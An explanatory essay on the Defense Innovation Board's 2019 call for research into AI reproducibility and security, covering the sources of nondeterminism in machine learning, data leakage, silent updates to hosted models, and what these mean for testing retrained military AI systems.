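# Reproducibility and Security Research for Military AI

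## What defence advisers asked for in 2019, and the basic terms

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, recommended that the US Department of Defense fund research into the reproducibility of artificial intelligence (AI) and its "novel security aspects". A result is reproducible if the same data, code and settings produce it again. Both requests are among twelve recommendations near the end of the board's report on ethics, *AI Principles*. AI here mostly means machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The department was already using such software in Project Maven, which applied it to the huge amounts of surveillance footage that the armed forces collect. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against their company's part in the project.

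The Defense Innovation Board was an independent federal advisory committee chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, with members from industry, universities and think tanks. The Board wrote that it does not speak for the Department of Defense, and that the department alone decides how to proceed. The department could "accept, modify, or reject" the Board's advice, according to an account of the report's launch from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

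The department's leaders had asked the Board for ethics principles in July 2018. The study took 15 months. The Board drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments, and it tested its drafts in a table-top exercise and in a classified session where participants looked for faults. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) records that the members voted unanimously for five principles on 31 October 2019. Military AI should be responsible (people answer for what it does), equitable (its makers take steps against unintended bias), traceable (technical experts understand how it was built and how it works), reliable (it has a defined domain of use and has been tested there) and governable (people or automatic safeguards can switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways). The twelve recommendations were meant to help the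 department put these principles, or any others it chose, into practice.

### The two requests

In Recommendation 6, the Board asked the Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which oversees the department's science and technology, to invest in research that makes AI systems more reproducible. It gave two reasons. First, AI researchers were having trouble reproducing results, so the department could contribute to "understanding how complicated AI models work". The Board added in a footnote that prominent researchers, some connected with NeurIPS, the field's best-known conference, had recently begun to tackle the technical and financial obstacles. Second, the research would help with the "black box" problem, by which the Board meant that people cannot understand how an AI system reaches a particular conclusion and therefore often distrust it.

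Neither reason is specific to the military. The second is also imprecise, because a team can rebuild an AI system from the same data and code, measure the same performance, and still not know why the system mistakes a hay bale for a truck. Reproducibility helps with explanation indirectly. A researcher who changes one part of a system can attribute a different outcome to that change only if the outcome would otherwise have stayed the same. The Board did not explain this, nor did it make a military case for reproducibility.

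Recommendation 5, "Invest in research on novel security aspects of AI", is about competition and deterrence between nations, and mentions cybersecurity only as a related field. The Board named two offices to fund the work, neither of them an engineering office: the Office of the Under Secretary for Policy, which handles defence strategy and relations with other governments, and the Office of Net Assessment, the department's in-house group for long-range comparison of the United States with its rivals. They were to study "new approaches to competition and deterrence in an age of AI", especially where AI combines with other fields such as cybersecurity, quantum computing, information operations or biotechnology. The Board listed as topics the dynamics of competition and escalation (how a confrontation becomes more violent), the spread of dangerous systems, the effects on strategic stability,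 the options for deterrence, and commitments between nations that would benefit every side.

The Defense Innovation Board gives its reasons for the spending in the longer supporting document to its *AI Principles*, not in the recommendation itself. The Board worried that poorly understood systems on opposing sides might react to each other faster than people could intervene, and cause what it called a "flash war". It also thought that AI might disrupt how states deter one another. A state can show resolve by moving troops or holding an exercise, but rivals can see much less of its software, and the victim of a digital attack may struggle to identify who launched it.

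### Where the technical weaknesses went

"Security" therefore has two senses here. Strategic security concerns relations between states, including whether AI makes war more likely or harder to stop. Technical security concerns whether an opponent can make an AI system fail, misbehave or give away secrets. Recommendation 5 uses the word in the strategic sense, but most of the programmes the department later funded concern technical security, so the recommendation's title is a poor guide to later work on "AI security".

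The Defense Innovation Board dealt with technical weaknesses mainly in the supporting document's discussion of the principle "Reliable". Its concerns there include adversarial attacks, which are deliberate manipulations of a learning system's data, inputs or components, and model inversion, in which an attacker works back from an AI system to the data it learned from. In an earlier chapter, the Board adds data poisoning, the corruption of the examples a system learns from, and attributes this weakness to machine learning's dependence on data. It wrote that these attacks "require new technical solutions and countermeasures". It thought the department should rely more heavily on, among other things, simulation, new test designs, and adaptive red teaming, in which a friendly group attacks a system and adjusts its methods as it learns.

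The Defense Innovation Board also requested research money for security, in Recommendation 11, though the heading refers only to expanding research into how to implement the ethics principles. The board asked for a project on "AI safety, security, and robustness" within the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, through which the department funds academic teams from several disciplines. The research and engineering office was to set up the project with the armed services' research offices, as the start of continuous basic research. The funder is therefore the same as for reproducibility, which makes sense because both are engineering problems and both affect whether anyone should believe a claim about how well a system works.

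The two senses are related, because a government's trust in its own systems and its view of how vulnerable an enemy's are can affect the risks it takes in a crisis. But evidence for a claim in one sense is rarely evidence for a claim in the other. Researchers learn little about how two governments would behave by fooling an image-recognition program, and they can't use a theory of deterrence to make the program harder to fool.

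### What the department adopted

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, accepted the Board's principles. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, contains all five in new wording. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* fairly describes them overall as "just about identical" to the Board's, but two of the changes matter for reproducibility and security.

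Under "Reliable", the Board had wanted testers to check the "safety, security, and robustness" of AI systems. The department kept the first two and replaced robustness with "effectiveness". A system that does its job on the test range can be called effective, but it is robust only if it keeps working when conditions change, including when someone changes them on purpose. Under "Governable", the Board had asked for a way to shut down systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The department shortened this to "unintended behavior", which removed the only mention of escalation in the five principles. The edits may not mean much, since the shorter phrase still covers escalation, the department kept "security", and its announcement gave no reasons for the changes. Still, the adopted text is a little further from both of the Board's research interests than the draft was.

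The department carried out the Board's first recommendation by formally adopting the principles. It also put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then its coordinating office for AI, in charge of implementing them, which is close to the tenth recommendation. The announcement contains no commitment to the research in recommendations 5, 6 and 11, so these remained advice that officials could follow, fund under another name or ignore.

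The Board no longer exists as a separate body. In January 2026 the department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, ordered the Board to merge with the older Defense Science Board, according to the department's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The department has since made 33 appointments to the combined board.

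### The basic terms, with drone images as the example

The terms of machine learning are easiest to follow in a concrete case. When the principles came out, Fox 5 NY's *DOD adopts 'ethical principles' for Artificial Intelligence* gave the example of software that scans aerial imagery for targets. Suppose the department wants a similar program to find vehicles in drone images.

The core of such a program is a model, a mathematical function that takes in an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a label, such as "truck", and the model's score for how well that label fits. The image enters the model as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each point. The output also depends on a second collection of numbers inside the model, called the weights. In symbols, the output is f(x; w), where x is the image and w is the full set of weights. Image models are usually neural networks,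 which pass the numbers through many layers of simple calculations. A modern one has millions of weights, far too many for an engineer to set by hand.

Training sets the weights. People first draw a box around every vehicle in a large number of images, so that each image x has a correct answer y. The training program typically starts from random weights, runs the model on a few images, and uses a formula called the loss, L, to measure how far the model's boxes are from the human ones. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next few images. After many rounds, it has found weights for which the average of L(f(x; w), y) over the training images is low. No one gives the model a definition of a truck, so anything that tends to appear with trucks in those images can influence the weights, such as the shape of the cab or the road underneath.

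A model might do well on its training images by memorising them, so developers hold back some of the labelled images, called the test set, and measure performance on those. If the test set contains 1,000 vehicles and the model finds 920, it has found 92% of them. The developers would also count false alarms, such as boxes the model drew around sheds and boulders. The 92% applies to a particular set of weights tested on a particular set of images. The model will perform similarly in another part of the world only to the extent that the images there resemble those in the test set. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model is used on and the data it was trained on, which is another of the concerns on the Board's list.

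Once the developers are satisfied with a model, they can freeze it, which means that its weights no longer change while it is in use. The alternative is online learning, in which a system keeps adjusting to new data in the field, so the system in service is no longer exactly the one that was tested. Freezing makes testing easier, though the Defense Innovation Board held that even frozen systems need new methods of verification. A frozen model also soon goes out of date. When the enemy introduces new vehicles, the developers retrain the model on new images, which produces new weights and so, strictly speaking, a new model with an unknown score. The Board expected the department to want such updates quickly, especially for systems deployed in a theatre of war, and warned that errors could accumulate across applications unless automatic checks on the data and on the choice of model kept pace.

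Test and evaluation is the formal process a military uses to measure a system against its requirements, before and after fielding. Testing produces measurements under stated conditions, and evaluation is the judgement of what they mean for the risk of relying on the system. The vehicle finder, for example, might be required to detect 90% of vehicles in desert terrain, by day, from a certain height. Developmental tests check progress towards that figure while engineers are still building the system, and operational tests then try it in conditions as realistic as the testers can arrange.

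The Board asked the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the government, how ready this process was for machine learning in 2019, and printed the answer in an appendix. MITRE found that the department's procedures and tools mostly took no account of AI. It expected AI systems to be harder to evaluate than ordinary software because they depend so heavily on data and their behaviour involves some chance. Software that recognises objects in images, including Project Maven's, was one of the two areas with the most work on test tools under way, so the vehicle finder is one of the easier cases. Many other AI projects had few such tools or none. As far as MITRE could tell, no organisation in the Office of the Secretary of Defense had a programme for early-stage research into how to test AI, and MITRE recommended funding one.

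The model might pass its test with 92% against a requirement of 90%. If the contractor retrains it next year by the same recipe, or an army laboratory does so from the same images and code, the new model might score only 85%. Nobody has attacked anything, but the certificate from the first test no longer describes what the soldiers have. Alternatively, the weights might stay the same while an enemy who knows the software is in use repaints his trucks until it stops detecting them. A score on unaltered test images covers neither case, so a military also has to ask whether the result will recur and whether it will hold against an enemy.

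## What reproducibility means in machine learning, and why it fails

Researchers use "reproducibility" to mean several different things. It can mean that a model gives identical output when run twice on the same image, that a retrained model gets the same score, that an independent team can obtain the same result, or that the model performs similarly well in new conditions. A vehicle detector that scores 92% and then 85% after retraining is not reproducible in the second sense.

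*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposes definitions for all fields. Reproducibility means consistent computational results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means consistent results across studies that ask the same question, each with its own data. Generalizability is the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations.

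The Academies noted that some fields use the first two words in contradictory ways. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, used them the other way round until 2020, so readers have to check which sense a paper uses. The definitions also don't cover a team that writes its own program and tests it on the original data, because it has neither the same code nor new data. It makes sense to count this as replication too, because the team is checking whether the method works as described, regardless of the particular program.

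| What someone repeats | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A run of the finished model | Weights, input and settings | Nothing intended |
| The training | Data, code and recipe | Usually the random choices, and so the weights |
| The study, by an independent team | The question and the described method | The code, the data or both |
| The use of the model, in new conditions | The weights | The place, season, camera or population |

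The vehicle finder could pass any of these tests and fail the next. Suppose the contractor freezes the model and runs it twice on 1,000 test vehicles, and it finds the same 920 both times. The contractor then trains nine more models by the same recipe, and they find anywhere from 85% to 93% of the vehicles. This spread is called build-to-build variation. A better recipe might give between 91% and 93% every time, but an army laboratory that writes its own program from the documentation might get only 80%, because the documentation omits a step that enlarges small vehicles before training. Once the contractor supplies the step, the laboratory gets 92% on its own desert images. The same model may still find only 60% of vehicles in snow.

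A system can also fail an earlier test and pass a later one. A language model might word its answers differently on every run and still get the same share of a thousand questions right.

### How one recipe produces different models

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the images, and often to flip or crop the images for variety. A computer makes these numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The formula always produces the same sequence from the same seed. Changing the seed changes the starting weights, and training then usually ends at different final weights.

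The order of the images affects the trained model even if the starting weights are the same. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and training moves w halfway towards each example's correct value. Starting from 0, the examples 1 and 3 move w to 0.5 and then to 1.75. In the opposite order, they move it to 1.5 and then back to 1.25. Each update starts where the last one ended, so the same two examples produce two different models. Order has the same kind of effect in a neural network, which has millions of weights and goes through many thousands of updates.

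Fixing the seed also fixes the starting weights and the order of the images, but rounding can still make two runs differ. Computers store most of a neural network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three digits, and a = 1230, b = 4 and c = 4. For (a + b) + c, the machine rounds 1234 to 1230, adds 4 and rounds to 1230 again. For a + (b + c), it adds 8 to 1230 and rounds 1238 to 1240.

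Real machines keep more digits, but the problem remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more drastic example. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The team also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

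Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most large neural networks run, split long sums among many cores. In some operations, each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which cores finish first. According to Thinking Machines Lab, programmers can avoid this in most operations with little loss of speed, but doing so significantly slows one step that is common in training language models. The resulting differences in the totals start out tiny, and training carries them forward from one update to the next.

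### Missing settings and selected results

An independent team also needs the hyperparameters, which are settings the developers chose by hand, such as the size of each update to the weights. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) gives evidence on how often papers supply enough detail. Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff, of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, tried to implement the methods of 255 papers, the oldest from 1984. He worked without the original code and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before his own version worked. In general, a paper passed if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He applied looser rules in some cases. For example, a claimed 700-fold gain in speed passed if he observed a 300-fold one.

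Raff reproduced 162 of the papers he attempted, or 63.5%. He succeeded more often with papers that stated their hyperparameters, and he never reproduced one that needed a computer cluster, although he had access to clusters. Neither the year of publication nor the release of code made a significant difference. Contact with the authors mattered far more. He wrote to authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors did not.

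The 63.5% figure is a poor estimate for machine learning as a whole. Raff made every attempt himself, picked papers that interested him, and started with common methods that others had often implemented. He acknowledged that a reply from an author may also have made him more persistent. A failed attempt also doesn't show that a paper was wrong. Raff rarely suspected false results, and one of his successes took four and a half years of intermittent work. The study is better evidence that papers often omit essential details that their authors could supply.

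AI agents that write and run code could greatly reduce the effort such attempts take, but what a success means would depend on what researchers gave the agent. Getting the original program to run reproduces a result, while succeeding from the paper's text alone replicates it in the sense Raff cared about, provided the agent's developers did not include the original code in its training data.

Selective reporting causes reproducibility failures even when a paper describes every setting. Suppose the recipe for the vehicle finder produces models that score 88% on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a developer who trains ten models and reports only the best can expect a genuine score of about 91%, but someone who follows the recipe once should expect 88%.

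Readers can't judge how much of a score is due to luck unless the paper reports the score's uncertainty, and many papers don't. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found that nine had no significance test or measure of uncertainty for their comparisons between models. One paper had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data and reported a score of 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that score.

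### Leakage and underspecification

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, focused on leakage. Leakage occurs when a model's training or testing includes a clue that would be absent in the situation the claim is about, which inflates the score. If a developer splits drone video into training and test images at random, for example, nearly identical frames of the same truck end up in both sets. The model can then score well by recognising that truck.

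Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields. The 22 papers covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers, and leakage appeared in every field. The total can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because the 22 papers are not a systematic sample. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the total as a lower bound, since most of the researchers who found the errors had read only the affected papers' text and not the code.

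They distinguish eight types of leakage. Four involve poor separation of training and test data, such as duplicates that appear in both. A fifth is the use of information the model should not have. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The other three arise when the test data do not represent the cases the claim is about, as when researchers claim to make predictions about new patients but test on patients whose other samples were in the training set.

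The civil-war papers show how much leakage can matter. Kapoor and Narayanan began with 124 papers and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested on separate data, and came with complete code and data. They found errors in four, which were also the only four to claim that complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better in three of the papers, and in the fourth their advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on the same scale. Twelve papers is a small sample, but the re-analysis measured how much the errors changed the results, which most earlier reviews had not done.

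These four results could be reproducible under the National Academies' definition, since anyone who reran the code on the same data would presumably get the published scores, including the effect of the mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan use a stricter definition, which also requires a correct analysis of the data. But they could correct the papers only because the original authors had shared their material.

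A developer with clean test data can still face underspecification, where models with equally good test scores behave differently in use. A large network has many sets of weights that fit the training images about equally well. One vehicle detector may rely on the shape of the cab, while another, trained with a different random seed, relies on the road under the truck. Both find 92% of the vehicles in a test set where nearly every truck is on a road. When drivers start parking on grass, the model that relies on roads misses their trucks.

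The move from roads to grass is a distribution shift. Underspecification means that the developer could not tell from the test which of the two models would still work after the shift. More test images from the same source do not help. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that worked on images from one hospital but not on another's, because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. To look for underspecification, a developer has to train several models and compare them on images where the possible clues appear separately.

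### Language models at temperature zero

Large language models make even the simplest test of reproducibility, getting identical output from a repeated run, hard to pass. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

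Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large Qwen model, from a family with openly available weights, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Next, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

He and his colleagues traced the differences between answers to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. GPU software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and everything written afterwards depends on that choice. A common explanation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, but He and his colleagues found that the calculations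 a language model makes when it answers do not normally depend on that order. The company then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that do a GPU's arithmetic, with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical, which is strong evidence that batching was the cause.

Later experiments found variation even without batching. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, sent questions one at a time and compared five inference engines, the programs that run trained models, with a reference program. They kept the weights, settings and type of GPU the same. On a set of school mathematics problems, one small reasoning model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. Each engine gave the same score with all twelve random seeds, so a laboratory that used only one engine would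 not have noticed the variation.

That 16.6-point gap is the largest in Pape and colleagues' main experiments, and they measured gaps of up to 17.2 points on another type of GPU. Without Ollama, the 16.6-point gap shrinks to about 5 points. They traced part of the variation to default settings that users can correct, and in 19 of 20 comparisons the engine did not change the ranking of the models. But they also surveyed 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that authors rarely report the software that ran their models, so readers usually can't tell whether two scores are comparable.

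Servers also save time by storing and reusing intermediate results for text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how this affects agents, which are language models that act by calling other programs. The experiment ran 80 multi-step tasks at temperature zero, one request at a time. With reuse switched off, repeated runs produced identical tokens in all ten configurations. With it switched on, a smaller Qwen model gave a different output than it did when computing everything afresh in 37.4% of tasks. The figure rose to 82.5% when the experimenters compressed the model's weights from 16 bits each to about four, as people often do to run models on cheaper hardware.

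In an agent, one changed token can alter an action, and the result of that action affects every later step. Individual answers can also change while the average score stays steady. In the same experiment, some answers to school mathematics problems went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

Numerical variation also matters at temperatures above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that it shifts token probabilities, most of all those between 0.2 and 0.8. But the shifts are similar in size across models, so the paper attributes differences in benchmark scores mostly to real differences between models.

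### Hosted models that change without notice

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the weights. Customers who use a model over the internet do not, and the provider may change the model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a well-known early case in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. The measure is strict because it counts correct code with stray formatting around it as a failure, but such code would also have failed for a customer whose software ran it automatically.

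*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an idea of how often this happens. The researchers queried 189 hosted models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and looked for sudden shifts in the token probabilities. They statistically inferred 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights, where customers might expect more stability. Two of the providers declined to share details when asked, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

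*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models online. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, and seven publish quantitative safety results, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now in service is the one the company evaluated. A customer who fixes the seed and sets the temperature to zero reduces random variation within one version, but has no guarantee that the provider will keep that version in place.

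Customers can monitor a hosted model for changes themselves. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts whose outputs change sharply after even a tiny change to the model, then sends those prompts regularly. The paper claims that the method can detect subtle changes at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. The method can alert customers to a change but can't restore the old model.

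### What the fixes cost

Fixing the seed takes almost no effort, but it controls only the randomness that comes from the random-number formula. It can also hide variation between builds, since a developer who always uses one seed never sees the results of others. PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, has a deterministic setting to control variation from the arithmetic. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the setting selects operations that always give the same result where these exist, and can stop with an error where they do not. Deterministic operations are generally slower.

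A container packages a program with the exact versions of the other software it needs, so a second team does not have to reconstruct them. Someone has to build and store the container, and it does not control which hardware the program runs on. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different GPU can change the results. With enough care, exact repetition across machines is possible. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that another computer with the same type of GPU reproduced the earlier output in all 80 tasks.

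Checklists take less effort than other defences against leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote one with 21 questions, in which researchers must, for instance, justify why their test data represent the cases in their claim. They tried it on the four faulty civil-war papers and found that it would have caught every error, but this was an easy test because they already knew what the errors were. They concede that authors can answer incorrectly, that nobody can check the answers without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may give reviewers false confidence.

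Training several models is the direct way to measure build-to-build variation, and usually the most expensive, because five models take five times the computing. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of five models has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and halving that would take twenty models. A developer can afford this for a small image model but rarely for a large language model, where one training run is already a major expense.

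Deterministic kernels make a deployed language model give identical output for identical input, but they run more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with its improved deterministic version. Less than two weeks later, the developers of the inference engine SGLang announced in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that they had adopted the approach. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's slowdown at about 34%.

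The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), eleven simultaneous requests produced 931 tokens a second in normal mode. When one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, can take up to 36.2 times as long with deterministic kernels. That figure is a maximum for one operation, and both papers propose alternatives, so their researchers had a reason to look for unfavourable cases. LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, then checks the output of requests that need determinism and redoes any part that fails. CoRun fills every batch up to the same size so that the ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order.

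Some researchers doubt that identical output is the right goal. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and for keeping the variation in a model's answers. The argument has some force for testing, because a tester who always sees the same answer can't tell that another was almost as probable unless they also record the probabilities or sample the model many times at a higher temperature.

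## Why a military needs results that can be reproduced

The Defense Innovation Board gave no specifically military reason to spend money on reproducibility. It could have argued as follows:

1. Officials decide whether to field an AI system on the strength of evidence that somebody produced earlier, often the company that sells it.
2. That evidence applies to the system in service only if the result recurs when engineers retrain the model, update it or move it to different hardware.
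3. A military can't easily fill gaps in the evidence, because it can run few realistic trials and because secrecy keeps outsiders from checking its results.
4. A military should therefore invest in making results recur.

The last step does not necessarily follow, since a military could instead test every new version from scratch. The argument's strength depends largely on how much a new test costs.

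### Where the evidence comes from

When a company trains a model for the Department of Defense, separate government organisations test it. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a paper in a journal for professional testers, argues that this separation makes many methods from machine-learning research inadequate for defence purchases. The department may have no right to see the company's training data, and security rules may stop the department from sharing its sensitive images with the company. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers also have different aims and test with different degrees of realism, so their results are hard to combine.

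Operational testers still rely partly on the contractor's own test results. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the rules for operational tests of AI, directs them to use all relevant data, including those results. This saves money, but testers can judge a result only if they know how the contractor got it. Programme managers must therefore give the test team the relevant datasets and trained models. Testers also help to draft contracts that secure access to the training methods, including the choice of hyperparameters. Asking for hyperparameters is sensible, because Raff had more success reproducing papers that stated them.

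### Frozen models also change

Reproducible training matters even if a model is frozen while in use, because engineers may retrain it later. Most current models stay fixed in the field, according to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). But people who briefed the study's committee warned that performance could change significantly with every update. The committee wrote that engineers who retrain a model under operational conditions need regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find out whether a change has broken anything.

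Updates could be frequent. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects them "in hours and days, not months and years", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports. The Air Force used to upgrade some of its large software systems every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. Shanahan expects the faster pace because AI becomes outdated, especially in a war, when the enemy is trying to corrupt it. May Casterline, who co-chaired the Air Force study, also told Federal News Network that AI constantly needs retraining on new data from the field. She works for Nvidia, which sells the hardware for such retraining, and neither she nor Shanahan was reporting a count of actual updates.

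Engineers can also change a model without retraining it. To fit it into a drone, they may have to compress its weights or convert it to run on a different chip, and the 2024 manual requires testers to consider the effects of both. The Air Force has many combinations of aircraft and computing hardware, so one approved model may exist in several forms. The National Academies' committee also expected that units far from home, without fast data links, would need to retrain and retest models on local computers. Two squadrons could then be using different models derived from the same approved one.

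### What a 95% score is worth after retraining

Suppose a company tests its vehicle detector on 400 images with one vehicle in each. The detector finds 380 vehicles, or 95%, and the army requires 92%. The company has also trained enough detectors with the same recipe to know that their true detection rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

Even with the same weights, the detector would score slightly differently on another 400 images. The standard error for a detection rate p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.95 × 0.05/400), or about 1.09 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.1 points, each way. The detector's true rate is therefore plausibly between 92.9% and 97.1%, all above the requirement.

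Now suppose the army receives a model that the company has retrained by the same recipe and nobody has tested. The 1.09 points of sampling error still apply to the old score. The model that earned the score may also have been a lucky or unlucky build, typically 2 points away from the recipe's average, and the new model will have its own luck of about the same size. If these errors are independent, their squares add up:

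1.09² + 2² + 2² ≈ 9.19

The square root is about 3.03 points, and 1.96 times that is 5.9, so the interval for the new model runs from 89.1% to the maximum of 100%. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the new model has about a one-in-six chance of falling short of 92%, even though the old one passed comfortably.

| Evidence about the model in service | Margin, in points | Lower end of the interval |
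|---|---|---|
| It scored 95% on 400 images | ±2.1 | 92.9% |
| An earlier build scored 95% on 400 images | ±5.9 | 89.1% |
| An earlier build scored 95% on 4,000 images | ±5.6 | 89.4% |
| An earlier build scored 95% on 400 images, and builds vary by only 0.5 points | ±2.5 | 92.5% |

Testing on ten times as many images barely helps, because it gives better information about a model that is no longer in service. Instead, the company can reduce the variation between builds, or the army can test the new model on another 400 images. If the new model also scores 95%, the margin returns to about 2.1 points. Research on reproducibility can therefore partly replace repeated testing, and vice versa. Without either, the army can be confident in an untested build only if the earlier one scored nearly 98%.

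All these margins are valid only if the 400 images are independent and resemble what the drone's camera will record. Four hundred frames from a single flight would contain much less information than 400 independent images, and none of the margins accounts for a change from desert to snow.

### The cost of another test

For image recognition, repeating a test can be quick. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, describes a developer on Project Maven whose automated system cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours. The system used images that the models' suppliers had not seen. A military with such a system has little reason to guess how a retrained detector will score on stored images, because it can run the test.

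But these tools measured only the accuracy of a model by itself. The committee found that they did not yet cover whole systems, in which a model depends on sensors, other software and people. Testing whole systems takes much more time and money. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation* lists obstacles including the small number of systems and runs that testers can afford and the difficulty of recreating combat conditions. With 20 live trials instead of 400 images, a 95% success rate would mean 19 successes, and one more failure would lower it to 90%.

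The National Academies' committee agreed with the department's operational test office that mission- or safety-critical systems, especially those that can kill, need an operational test before each substantive update enters service. It suggested running these tests in a realistic simulation to save time. It also expected later versions to mostly need shorter tests, depending on how much had changed.

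Reproducibility matters most when testers want to shorten the testing of an updated model. They can justify a shorter test only if the new version behaves like the old one except where the engineers meant to change it. In ordinary software, an engineer who edits one function can often show that the rest of the program is untouched. Retraining can alter every weight in a model, so adding pictures of a new tank might also make a detector worse at finding trucks it already recognized. Testers can safely keep more of their earlier evidence if the training recipe gives consistent results from build to build.

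### Secrecy and outside checks

Outsiders find errors that developers miss, but only if they can see the work. Kapoor and Narayanan could correct the civil-war papers because the original researchers had shared their code and data. Nobody outside government could do the same for a classified detector.

The American public has also lost access to much of the official record of weapons testing. In 2026 the operational test office withdrew its annual reports from public view, including some that had been available for years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Readers now need a Pentagon identity card. An official said the reports were withdrawn because foreign adversaries could use AI to compile detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. The law requires the office to publish the reports online, and Senator Elizabeth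 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested that public reports help ensure serious faults get fixed.

The official's worry has some basis, since a good test report describes exactly when a system fails, which is useful to an enemy. But removing every report, including old ones, is a crude response. The department could instead withhold the details of current weaknesses and publish how many trials it ran, whether the testers were independent, and whether the system met its requirements.

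Secrecy is a weaker reason for reproducibility research than it first appears, because outsiders without the data can't check even a perfectly reproducible result. A secretive organisation first needs a second internal team with full access and no stake in the answer. Reproducibility then makes that team's work easier, because it can rerun the company's test and treat any difference in the results as a sign that something is wrong.

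### Repeatable errors and field performance

Leakage can make a result reproducible and wrong. Ten builds of a detector might all score 95% but fail on unfamiliar trucks, and the similarity of their scores might make officials more confident in the false figure.

Separate test data can solve this problem, though reproducibility research does not. The 2024 manual requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the development data, and testers must not share it with the developers. It must include both familiar and unfamiliar cases. If a programme could make only one improvement, such a test set would be worth more than reducing variation between builds, because greater precision is of little use when the tests measure the wrong quantity.

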